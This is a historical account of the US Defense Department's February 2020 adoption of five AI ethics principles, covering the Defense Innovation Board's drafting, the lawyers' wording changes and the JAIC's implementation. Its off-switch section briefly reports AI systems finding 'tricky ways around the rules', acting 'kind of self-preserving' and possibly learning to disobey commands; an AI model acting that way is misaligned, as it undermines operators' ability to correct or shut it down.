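# The Pentagon's Adoption of AI Ethics Principles in February 2020

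## From the Defense Innovation Board's advice to Esper's decision

On 24 February 2020 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also known since September 2025 as the Department of War) announced that it had adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI). Secretary of Defense Mark Esper made the decision on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside technologists and academics, which had issued its recommendations on 31 October 2019. The principles commit the Department to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in both combat and non-combat uses.

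American forces were already bound by the Constitution, Title 10 of the US Code (the body of statute on the armed forces), the law of war and international treaties. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense press release announcing the new principles, describes them as building on these rules. According to the release, the existing rules are technology-neutral, while AI brings "new ethical ambiguities and risks". One existing policy, Directive 3000.09, came close to the subject. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 to govern autonomy in weapon systems. But the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the report containing its recommendations, points out that the directive addresses neither AI as such nor AI unrelated to weapons. The directive therefore did not cover, for example, a program that predicts when a helicopter part will fail.

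### The Board and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Board is a federal advisory committee, which under American law advises officials and meets in public but makes no decisions. Its chair in these years was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Inside Defense noted that he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the time of the announcement. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) list twelve voting members, including Kurt DelBene of Microsoft; Marne Levine of Facebook; Daniela Rus, who directed computer science and AI research at MIT; Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University; and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The members were unpaid. They wrote in their report that the Board "does not speak for DoD" and that the Department alone would decide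 what to do with the recommendations, so Esper was free to ignore them.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), by contrast, was an office inside the Pentagon with projects to deliver. In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, told the Department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to set it up. Its director from about the start of 2019 was Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who reported to Deasy. (Later mentions of Shanahan refer to the general.) He described the office to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 (Shanahan, 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). The JAIC was to speed up the delivery of AI, spread it across the Department and coordinate the various efforts. Its early projects included forecasting maintenance on H-60 helicopters, supporting the response to wildfires and hurricanes, and detecting intruders on military networks.

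The JAIC would coordinate every Pentagon AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but Shanahan told the senators that this gave it no control over how the armed services ran or funded their own projects. Its purpose was to get AI into the field faster, which could conflict with its responsibility for ethics. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) lists AI governance, policy and ethics among the things the JAIC existed to facilitate.

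### Why the Pentagon wanted principles

The Pentagon adopted AI ethics principles partly because it had already promised them. Its 2018 AI strategy, a classified document whose public summary came out in February 2019, listed "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of five pillars. The strategy said the Department would set out its "vision and guiding principles" for lawful and ethical AI, but it did not include the principles themselves.

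Congress had also required the Secretary, in Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, to name a senior official to coordinate work on AI. The role went to the JAIC's director, whose duties included helping to develop "appropriate ethical, legal and other policies" for the use of AI in operations. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board placed its own work under this mandate.

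The dates make it hard to treat the statute as the origin, though. The Act became law on 13 August 2018. The Board said its study lasted 15 months, which would put the start at the end of July 2018, counting back from its vote on 31 October 2019. The 15 months is presumably rounded, so a two-week gap is weak evidence, but the study seems to have been under way, or at least requested, by the time the law passed.

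Shortly before, Google employees had protested against their company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large attempt to use AI in operations. Maven's software picks out people and objects in drone video, a job previously done by human analysts. Shanahan had run the project before he moved to the JAIC. In 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google had been quietly helping, and some of its staff were appalled that their employer might be helping the military find human targets. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against the work, according to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, an article for the journal *Arms Control Today*. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. According to Klare, Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, asked the Board for principles after this revolt because the Pentagon needed Silicon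 Valley's engineers and feared more refusals. Klare also cites pressure from the public campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

Shanahan told reporters on the day of the announcement that the Pentagon would have drawn up principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry", Military Times reported. But he returned to Maven himself at the same briefing. He said that if the Pentagon had had the principles three years earlier, and had been open with a big technology company from the start about what it was doing and why, "maybe we would have had a different outcome".

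That "maybe" is warranted. Openness would have answered the complaint that Google's part in Maven had been a secret, but it would have done less for employees who objected to Maven's purpose, since the principles apply to combat systems and rule out no category of weapon. The Pentagon had also found other contractors to take Google's place by 2020, so it had lost trust more than capacity. In an Associated Press story carried by TribLive, Shanahan said the principles were helping to regain support in an industry where "there was a thirst for having this discussion". AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) more bluntly described the adoption as a measure aimed at persuading American technology giants to collaborate with the military.

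Both accounts can be partly right. The strategy and the statute would probably have led to some set of principles eventually. The Google revolt better explains why Mattis asked when he did, and perhaps why he asked a committee chaired by a former Google chief.

### The Board's study

The Board held two public listening sessions at universities and accepted written comments from anyone, receiving almost 200 pages. It also ran three roundtables for invited experts, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers, arms control activists and technology entrepreneurs. In all, more than 100 experts from inside and outside the government contributed. The supporting document also mentions dozens of research interviews. It gives the length of the process as 12 months from the Pentagon's initial request, while the main report gives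 15. The difference may just be the time it took to get started.

The Board tested its draft against realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence on how armed forces might use AI. It used a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for a plan's weak points as an opponent would, and a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through an invented situation step by step. Most other AI principles had undergone less testing. The Board observed that many existing sets had "generated more questions than answers" about the limits of AI's use.

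The Board's members were outsiders, but they worked closely with the people they were advising. The Pentagon formed an informal working group on principles and ethics to assist them, which included officials from close partner countries and met 13 times. In his Senate testimony of March 2019, seven months before the vote, Shanahan said that the JAIC was "working closely" with the Board and providing input. The officials who would implement the principles thus helped shape the advice before it was formally delivered, which partly explains why it met so little resistance afterwards. The Board also heard from critics. Klare reports that the three roundtables took place behind closed doors, but a representative of the Arms Control Association submitted a statement that urged human control over all weapon systems and automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that loses contact with its operators.

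The Board presented its text at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 and approved it there, after adding detail to the last principle about how to switch off a misbehaving system.

### Four months to a signature

By then Mattis had left office, so the recommendations went to Esper. Within days, Esper spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another advisory body that Schmidt chaired. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Secretary of Defense Esper Calls on Private Sector to Join Forces*, he stressed the need for principles and asked companies to join the Pentagon in leading the world in "responsible AI research and application". But he did not publicly commit to the Board's five principles, and in December Klare wrote that their fate was unknown.

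Pentagon lawyers then reworked some of the wording during an internal review. On 18 February 2020, Defense One's *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI* quoted a JAIC spokesman, Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, as saying that the Department was in the "final stages" of adopting principles for the whole military. Unnamed sources told the reporter, Patrick Tucker, that the policy would stay close to the Board's draft.

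Esper then approved the principles in a memorandum. The press briefing was on Monday 24 February, though one official caption gives a different date. That caption, to the Pentagon's video *DOD Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) on DVIDS, the military's media distribution service, dates the event to 21 February. The data beneath it give 24 February for the recording. The log of the live webcast (DVIDS, 2020), which has the briefing starting at 1:31 p.m., and the photographer's caption in *DOD CIO, JAIC Director Brief on Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (Ferdinando, 2020) also give 24 February.

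The stray date in the video caption is likely the date of the decision. In a Department of Defense (2021) memorandum of 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles "adopted by the Department on February 21, 2020", a Friday. Esper probably signed that day and the Pentagon published on the Monday, which fits the Military Times report of a memorandum "released Monday". Both dates appear in later writing, 21 February for the adoption and 24 February for the announcement.

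Esper left the announcement to Deasy and Shanahan, who took questions for about 45 minutes. According to the Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, Deasy said that Esper had directed him to adopt the five principles formally. In its press release, the Department named the JAIC the "focal point" for coordinating their implementation, which it would do partly through working groups it already ran with the armed services. Shanahan said that guidance on procurement, technical safeguards and training would follow, and that he had hired an ethicist to help. He said that devising the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was understanding where they needed to apply (Klare, 2020, *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*).

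### The case Esper made

Esper began his public statement by saying that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI" to keep their strategic position, win future wars and protect the international order. He then said that AI would change much about the battlefield, but not America's commitment to "responsible and lawful behavior". Klare took this to mean that rapid weaponization remained the top priority. The Pentagon's budget request, presented the same month, supports that reading, with $800 million sought for the JAIC and Project Maven together.

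Much of the rest of the argument concerned China and Russia. Shanahan told the briefing that their military use of AI "raises serious concerns about human rights, ethics and international norms", and that he did not believe either country was having a conversation like this one. European allies, by contrast, had much in common with the Americans on the subject. *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (Lopez, 2020), the Department's own news story, also quotes him as saying that the first nation to master AI will prevail on future battlefields, and that long-term leadership in the technology will go to whichever country "successfully implements AI principles". He offered no evidence for the second claim, which isn't obvious. It holds if principles bring in engineers and allies who would otherwise stay away, which takes the argument back to Google.

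Esper gave a fuller version of this argument later in 2020, in a speech to a Pentagon symposium published as *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*. He cited President Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI would be "ruler of the world", and the Chinese Communist Party's aim to lead in AI by 2030. He spent longer on China's use of AI at home, including its camera networks and its surveillance of Uighurs and of protesters in Hong Kong, and warned that Beijing would sell the same tools to other autocrats. He contrasted this with the February decision, which he said had made the American military the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI. He said the principles would show Americans and foreign governments that the United States was the "global security partner of choice".

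Schmidt took a similar view. At the Board's next public meeting, in Austin on 5 March 2020, he said that members had met with Esper several times and that Esper kept pressing them on AI, talent and reducing foreign influence in the American technology sector. Schmidt said he was "beyond excited" about the principles, in which the Board had "heavily participated", and he expected them to become the standard by which other countries would be judged. He also called the Board a "small component" of the JAIC. He was speaking off the cuff, and the Board was not legally part of the JAIC, but after more than a year of joint work it is easy to see why the distinction had become unclear.

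## The five principles and how the Pentagon changed their wording

The Board started with 25 draft principles and cut them to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. The Pentagon kept the five names and their order but rewrote the sentence under each one. Shanahan told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the Department, and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's text, Navy Times reported. He also said the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain the military (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020)).

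"Should" became "will" throughout. The Board wrote its principles as goals for the Department, and as an adviser it could hardly have written anything stronger, so part of this change simply reflects who was writing. "AI systems" also became "AI capabilities", with no obvious effect on scope. The other main changes are these:

| Principle | The Board's text (October 2019) | The adopted text (February 2020) |
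|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" | "DoD personnel" |
| Responsible | "judgment" | "judgment and care" |
| Responsible | responsibility extends to "outcomes" | no mention of outcomes |
| Equitable | "avoid" unintended bias | "minimize" unintended bias |
| Equitable | bias that would cause "harm to persons" | any unintended bias |
| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
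| Reliable | "domain of use" | "uses" |
| Reliable | "robustness" | "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "harm or disruption" | "consequences" |
| Governable | "human or automated" deactivation | ability to "disengage or deactivate" |
| Governable | "escalatory or other behavior" | "behavior" |

### Responsible

The Defense Innovation Board argued in its supporting document that AI systems are tools with no legal or moral standing, so only people can be held responsible for what the systems do. It described three layers of responsibility. The people who design, buy and test a system are responsible for it before it is deployed, and commanders and operators are responsible during the fighting. Afterwards, the Department can punish violations of the law of war or of military law, and the United States is responsible for internationally wrongful acts by its forces.

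Commanders need to know enough to carry that responsibility. The Board compared their position to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. An officer who orders the use of a system without knowing how it behaves has acted voluntarily and intentionally, but isn't informed. The Board also worried that opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than leaders could back down. It pointed to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices hit preset limits. A military version might cap the force a system can use or require further authorization for some operations.

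The adopted text drops "outcomes" and adds "care". There is a plausible legal reason for this, though Shanahan didn't give it in his general remark about lawyers. As the Board noted in its main report, under the law of war, commanders are judged on their good faith and on what they knew at the time. Responsibility for outcomes could make an officer answer for a result that nobody could have foreseen, whereas care is a standard of conduct. But according to Breaking Defense, Michael McQuade, the Carnegie Mellon research chief who presented the principles for the Board, had told reporters, "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well,'" and the change weakens that point.

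Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" makes it clearer who has to act, but it leaves out contractors' engineers. The Board had wanted vendors and contractors to think about responsibility from the start. It warned that some defense suppliers might take more risks because the government protects them against claims from third parties.

### Where "appropriate levels" of judgment comes from

The lawyers didn't change "appropriate levels of judgment", probably because the Pentagon already used the phrase. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Board extended this standard to AI in general, including systems for personnel, health care and logistics. The word "care" may also come from the directive. According to the Department of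 Defense summary of its 2023 revision, people who use such weapons must do so with "appropriate care".

At international talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, American diplomats defended the word "appropriate" by saying that no single level of human judgment was correct for every weapon. The right level would depend on factors such as what the weapon does, how its operator interacts with it, how close civilians are and the kind of risk involved. On this view, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea could need less human judgment at the moment of firing than a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

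The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets, once activated, without further human intervention. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to activate the weapon. Some reports in February 2020 made the directive sound stricter than it was. According to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, it "requires humans to be in control of automated weapons", which most readers would take to mean that a person approves each attack.

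The 2023 revision kept this approach. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense (2023)). Under the Department of Defense's revised *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either end the engagement automatically or get more input from an operator.

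"Appropriate levels" still lacked a clear definition in mid-2026, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Equitable

The Board avoided the word "fair". Armed forces want an unfair advantage over their enemies, partly because it may deter war. "In many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair," McQuade said at the October meeting, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. The Board was concerned about unintended bias. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat, because in combat the Department already intends to harm its adversaries where that is lawful.

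Its examples therefore come mostly from office work. A program that picks people for promotion could learn from past decisions and repeat their prejudices. In Idaho, a judge ruled in 2016 against an automated tool that the state's Medicaid program used to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not told recipients the formula, and the tool had flawed data and statistical errors. The Board wasn't sure that the tool counted as AI, but thought AI could go wrong in the same way. It wanted checks on historical data, protection for personal information, and a way for staff to dispute such a tool's results about them.

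Some bias is useful. For example, the Board wanted targeting systems to be better at identifying enemy combatants while keeping harm to civilians low. Klare connects the principle to the Google protesters' fears of bias in target identification, so outsiders may have expected more from it in combat than the Board did.

"Minimize" is probably more realistic than "avoid", though it looks weaker. The Board observed that every AI system has some bias, because somebody has to choose its data and its measures of success. Both versions require only "deliberate steps", so a biased system would not by itself breach either. Removing "harm to persons" dropped the reason most people care about bias, but it also widened the principle. It now covers, for example, a maintenance program that neglects one type of helicopter, even if nobody gets hurt.

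Some later drafters have dropped the reference to bias altogether. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a Senate bill whose five requirements closely follow the five principles, would instead have the Pentagon take deliberate steps to ensure "accuracy". Accuracy isn't the same as lack of bias, since a model can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people.

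### Traceable

A traceable system is one whose workings and history people can examine. The Board took the term from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI principles, which the United States had approved in May 2019.

Much of this is documentation. While a system is in development, its makers should record where the data came from, how they collected and labeled it, and what it is suitable for. The Board recommended datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which briefly describe a trained model's purpose, training data and test results. Technology companies were then trying out both formats. Once the system is in use, the Department should log who uses it and for what, which would help it catch people who reuse a model for a job it wasn't meant to do.

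Systems that keep learning from new data are harder to trace because nobody can keep track of everything that has shaped them. The Board suggested testing them automatically with hypothetical cases and saving the answers as a history of their behavior. It also proposed reviews after each deployment, but noted that small devices at the front may not have room for the necessary data.

Shanahan said the Pentagon had gone further than the Board on this principle, because "relevant personnel" is broader than "technical experts". He had a point, since an operator or a military lawyer may need to understand a system without being an expert in it, and the Board says so elsewhere in its supporting document. But someone has to decide who is relevant, and a narrow definition could shrink the group again.

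The opening of the sentence also changed, from the Board's call for an "AI engineering discipline" advanced enough to give experts this understanding, which is a goal for a whole profession. The adopted text applies to how the Department develops and deploys its AI capabilities. This is easier to check, because an inspector can ask whether the people working with a particular system understand it.

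### Reliable

The fourth principle requires each AI system to have a defined use and to be tested within that use. The military has long tested weapons, but the Board thought the Pentagon's usual methods were insufficient for some machine learning, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data. A system that keeps learning after deployment differs somewhat from the version testers approved, so checks must continue while it runs. Even a frozen model, which has stopped learning, needs new test methods. It can also fail when conditions in the field differ from those in its training data.

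Testing is harder when AI systems are combined. The Board wanted testers to consider how several systems behave together, but admitted that covering all the possible situations "may in fact be impossible". It wanted the effort to depend on the risk. A system that puts no one's life, well-being or property at risk might need little or no assurance, while one that puts lives at risk needs much more.

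The lawyers made three small changes to the reliability principle that together loosen it. They replaced "domain of use" with "uses". A domain of use naturally includes the conditions in which a system works, such as terrain, weather and type of sensor, while a use can be just the task. They also replaced "robustness", which concerns how well a system copes with odd or hostile conditions, with "effectiveness", which concerns whether it does its job. A careful tester would check both, but a system can be effective on a normal day and still fail when an enemy tries to fool it. Finally, systems that should be "tested and assured" became capabilities "subject to testing and assurance", which sounds more like a procedure than a result.

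### Governable

The Board expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and the last principle is about keeping control when they do. The Board asked designers to work out possible failures in advance, including those caused by enemy manipulation or a system's ability to modify itself. In high-risk work, a system should detect when it has left its domain of use. It might then ask a human operator for guidance or stop.

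Interrupting a system that learns may distort what it learns. The Board cited research showing that reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward, could learn to behave optimally despite interruptions.

In the Board's text, "harm" also covered damage to the Department's own networks, communications and ability to make decisions. "Unintended consequences" includes all of that and more, although it's hard to see how any designer could avoid every unintended consequence.

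The adopted text also drops the word "escalatory". In December 2019, before the adoption, Klare wrote that this principle was of particular concern to arms controllers because it bears on whether commanders can stop a crisis, especially a nuclear one, from escalating by accident. The deletion did not change the principle's literal scope, because "escalatory or other behavior" already covered any behavior. But it removed the only mention of escalation in the five principles, so nothing in the adopted text prompts testers to look for escalation.

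### The off switch

The Board's draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, without specifying who or what would do it. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist and co-founder of Applied Invention, objected at the meeting on 31 October 2019. Federal News Network reported that in his own work he had seen AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules" and sometimes behave in ways that were "kind of self-preserving". He wanted the principle to state that a human could deactivate any of the Department's AI systems.

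Hillis was taking part by phone. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, deliberations among seven members "swirled around" the off switch, and technical difficulties made the discussion harder. Schmidt then proposed a compromise under which either a human or an automatic system could deactivate an AI system that was acting out of order (Defense Daily, 2019). VentureBeat reported the amendment as calling for "human disengagement", but the Board's published text has "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The members approved the principles unanimously by voice vote.

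Hillis got the word "human" into the text, but not the requirement he wanted. Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the Board, told reporters that the draft had already allowed a human to turn a system off, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin also described automatic safeguards, such as simple software with fixed rules that monitors the less predictable AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared such hardware to the gear that kept old fighter planes from shooting their own propellers. McQuade said that whether people or a machine deactivated a system was "probably not as relevant" as making sure it happened.

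The Board had another reason not to insist on a complete off switch. The Pentagon already had non-AI weapons that nobody could turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". The Board still thought it reasonable to worry about systems that learn to disobey commands.

When the lawyers removed "human or automated" in February 2020, they came close to restoring the draft that Hillis had objected to. Navy Times listed the deletion among changes that could be contentious. For the most part, though, the deletion did not remove a human off switch, because a system with only an automatic cutoff already met the Board's text and also meets the adopted one. Shanahan likewise said that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, without specifying whether a person has to do it.

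The common reading could be right only if "human or automated" meant that a system must allow both, as "access by stairs or elevator" suggests that a building has both. Federal News Network's description of a switch that a system or an operator could trigger somewhat supports this interpretation, but Medin and McQuade, who had just voted for the words, did not explain them that way. Still, the deletion removed the principle's only reference to human intervention, and with it a hint that designers should at least consider a manual switch.

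Later documents differ on deactivation. A list of international measures on military AI that the United States endorsed, which the 315th Airlift Wing published on its website, mentions deactivation only as an example of how states might respond to unintended behavior. Coons and Reed's bill is closer to what Hillis wanted. It requires human operators to keep "a means for human intervention" to disengage or deactivate a system, but it exempts several kinds of weapon, including some defenses against sudden attacks.

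### An invented example

The principles cover systems that scan aerial imagery for targets, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2020). Suppose a contractor builds a model to flag possible missile launchers in drone images and trains it on pictures of deserts, where it does well. The Air Force then uses it in snowy farmland, where it mistakes grain trailers for launchers. An analyst accepts one of the flags, and a commander orders a strike that kills a farmer.

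The change from "domain of use" to "uses" could matter most here. The Board's text would have required the program office to define the domain, and a sensible definition would have mentioned desert terrain, so the move to snow would have been an obvious warning sign. The adopted text would let the office define the use as "flagging missile launchers" and argue that the use had not changed. The office could also cite good effectiveness scores from the desert, whereas a robustness test should have included unfamiliar terrain.

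The analyst is better off under the adopted version of "traceable". She is not a technical expert, but she surely counts as "relevant personnel", so she should have known what kind of pictures the model was trained on. She might then have questioned the flag.

After the strike, the Board's wording would make human beings responsible for the outcome, including the contractor's engineers if they had failed to warn anyone about the snow. The adopted wording applies to the analyst, the commander and the program office, and requires them to use appropriate judgment and care. If the contractor had hidden the problem from them, they might be able to show that they met that standard, and the principle would not cover the contractor.

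The changes to "equitable" make little difference. The model's errors fall on farmers, which counts as harmful bias under the Board's text and unintended bias under the adopted text, and both require the Department to take deliberate steps against it. Dropping "human or automated" also matters little, because software that suspends the model when the images look too unlike its training data would satisfy either version, even if the analyst couldn't turn the model off herself.

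## What the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center did to apply the principles

In February 2020, the Pentagon made the JAIC responsible for coordinating theiw whole Department's use of the principles, but gave it no power to enforce them. The JAIC could write guidance, train people and run working groups, but it couldn't order the Army to delay a system or cut the budget of a Navy project that ignored its advice. RAND, a research organization that studied the Pentagon's AI work for Congress and the JAIC's director, reported in December 2019 that the JAIC "does not have directive or budget authorities". Megan Lamberth, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, quoted this in RSIS's *AI Ethical Principles* (2020) and called the gap between the JAIC's mandate and its authority the office's foremost challenge.

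At the 24 February briefing, officials said the Department would not field AI that failed to meet the principles, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). The JAIC could keep that promise only for its own projects.

Congress strengthened the JAIC somewhat in the defense act for 2021. The act let the center buy technology itself, had it report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, and gave it a board of advisers whose duties included ethics, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021). These changes did not put the JAIC in command of the armed services. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that the Pentagon was still writing guidance on which of its parts were responsible for what in AI.

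### Alka Patel

Nextgov's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist* (2019) reported that on 30 August 2019, two months before the Board's vote, Shanahan promised to hire "someone who has a deep background in ethics" to work alongside the Pentagon's lawyers. At the February briefing he said he had made the hire but did not name the person. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that his spokesman, Abrahamson, named Alka Patel on 28 February. Her LinkedIn profile showed that she had been on the JAIC's policy team since January, before Esper adopted the principles.

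Patel is a lawyer who earned her law degree and MBA at Duquesne University, according to her biography in MIT Sloan Management Review. She had been a managing director and senior counsel at the Bank of New York Mellon and run a center at Carnegie Mellon University that worked on risk and regulation in areas including AI and privacy. Her most direct experience of AI ethics seems to have been a research internship at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which she began in July 2019.

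Abrahamson didn't say whether she was the promised ethicist. He said in Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020) that Shanahan had meant to hire a team, and that this "was always the intent". Shanahan's original words describe one person, so this sounds like a revision after the fact, though probably a sensible one. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in the same article that anyone seeking all the necessary expertise in one person was "looking for a unicorn". Sheppard was more concerned about whether the new hires would have any influence or would end up "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy".

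The Pentagon didn't disclose Patel's title at first, but she was later identified as the JAIC's first Head of AI Ethics Policy. She led a new subcommittee on Responsible AI, the Department's name for its wider effort to put the principles into practice. She also helped run the JAIC's policy team, which advised on other aspects of AI as well.

### The subcommittee and the Champions

The Responsible AI Subcommittee first met in March 2020 and met monthly after that. It was part of the Department's existing working group on AI, and its job was to develop ethical and legal frameworks for buying and using the technology. Its members included representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *JAIC Creates Subcommittee for DoD AI Ethics Oversight*.

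The JAIC couldn't give the services orders, so regular meetings with their staff were a reasonable substitute. But the only account of how the subcommittee worked is the JAIC's own. *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, a review the JAIC published in January 2021, reports that the subcommittee had about 50 members from all the Department's major components. It mentions efforts on "policy and governance processes", but no decision or document that came out of them.

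According to FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles*, Patel's second project, the Responsible AI Champions pilot, resembled a program at Microsoft. It was meant to train a few people from different jobs, who would then teach colleagues on their own teams and report concerns. FedScoop expected participants from across the Department, but all 15 came from the JAIC. MeriTalk reported that they worked in areas such as human resources, acquisition and budgeting.

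The pilot began in late April 2020, while the JAIC was teleworking because of the pandemic, and lasted nine weeks. After initial training, the group met weekly with experts from several fields for presentations, small-group discussions and case studies. Patel wanted the pilot to give participants practice in applying the principles to their own work "rather than a lecture series". For instance, a contracting officer might consider what documents to demand from a company that sells a trained model.

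In July the JAIC announced the pilot's "proven initial success" and cited "very positive feedback from the cohort members". Such feedback is weak evidence of success, since people can enjoy a course without changing how they work. The JAIC didn't point to any project that had changed as a result of the pilot.

Patel planned a second pilot for the wider Department in spring 2021, but it's unclear whether it took place. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a fact sheet from the CDAO, the office that absorbed the JAIC, lists other training pilots among the Department's achievements but doesn't mention the Champions. Those pilots included lessons on Responsible AI for different kinds of job, so some of the training did spread beyond the JAIC.

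### A model card for Project Salus

The Board had recommended model cards to make AI traceable, and the JAIC tried one on Project Salus, a system it had built to predict COVID-19 hotspots, supply shortages and panic buying. The JAIC started the project in late March 2020 for the National Guard and US Northern Command, the military headquarters for defending the American homeland. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020), Salus could cover the whole country or focus on one zip code, and in some cases on a single store. It used census data and retailers' records of which products left the shelves and when. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, said his team looked at buying trends, not individuals' purchases.

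Only the JAIC's January 2021 review documents the card, and it doesn't describe the contents. A useful card would have listed the retailers that supplied the data, so that a National Guard planner would know to put less trust in forecasts for neighborhoods with few of those stores. It would also have reported how well the model performed after the pandemic disrupted shopping habits.

Mulchandani hoped that Salus could become a logistics platform for all the services, which would "plug in different datasets". Salus was also a prototype for part of a much larger plan to link the military's weapons, vehicles and personnel digitally. The Board had worried about people reusing a model for a job it wasn't meant to do. A card stating the model's original purpose and data would help prevent that.

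The JAIC said it wanted to use model cards in all its projects. It was also developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment, and planned to build such tools into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI.

### Turning ethics into tests

Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's chief of testing, had taken part in the Champions pilot. In August 2020 she told a government technology conference that ethical requirements were by nature "very qualitative" and that testers had to make them "very quantifiable for each product", as Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020) reported.

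Some principles are easier to test than others. A tester could check Salus for bias by comparing its errors in rich and poor zip codes, and for reliability by tracking its accuracy over time. Someone would still have to decide how large an error was acceptable. It's hard to see what measurement would show that an officer had exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Pinelis called her approach "devsecethops", a play on the software industry's "DevSecOps", in which developers build security into a program from the start and keep checking it. Her version added ethical requirements. A company would submit its model to a test harness, software that runs the model on representative data and scores the results. The company could then fix the problems and resubmit. If the model did well enough, the JAIC would test it as part of a larger system and with its intended users. The JAIC bought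 a harness for its logistics projects to measure "model accuracy and other metrics", with no ethical metrics specified.

Pinelis said that her team had "tried to build ethics into every piece" of its testing. But she told FedScoop, in *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*, that few of the JAIC's programs were mature enough to go through every type of test. Mulchandani, by then acting director, said that people still did much of the testing by hand because they lacked good tools. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) concluded that existing methods could not ensure the performance and safety of AI systems, especially those whose failure could endanger people. That made the "reliable" principle difficult for any Pentagon office to satisfy.

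### The AI Partnership for Defense

The JAIC also hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for friendly countries to discuss military AI, on 15 and 16 September 2020. The first day covered ethical principles and military uses of AI, and the second covered implementation. About 100 officials from 13 countries took part online, about 80 of them foreign, according to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020). Besides the United States, the countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden.

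Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, said the partnership was "not about countering anybody". He personally wanted the members to share data and work together on algorithms, and he saw policy discussions, including those on ethics, as the place to start.

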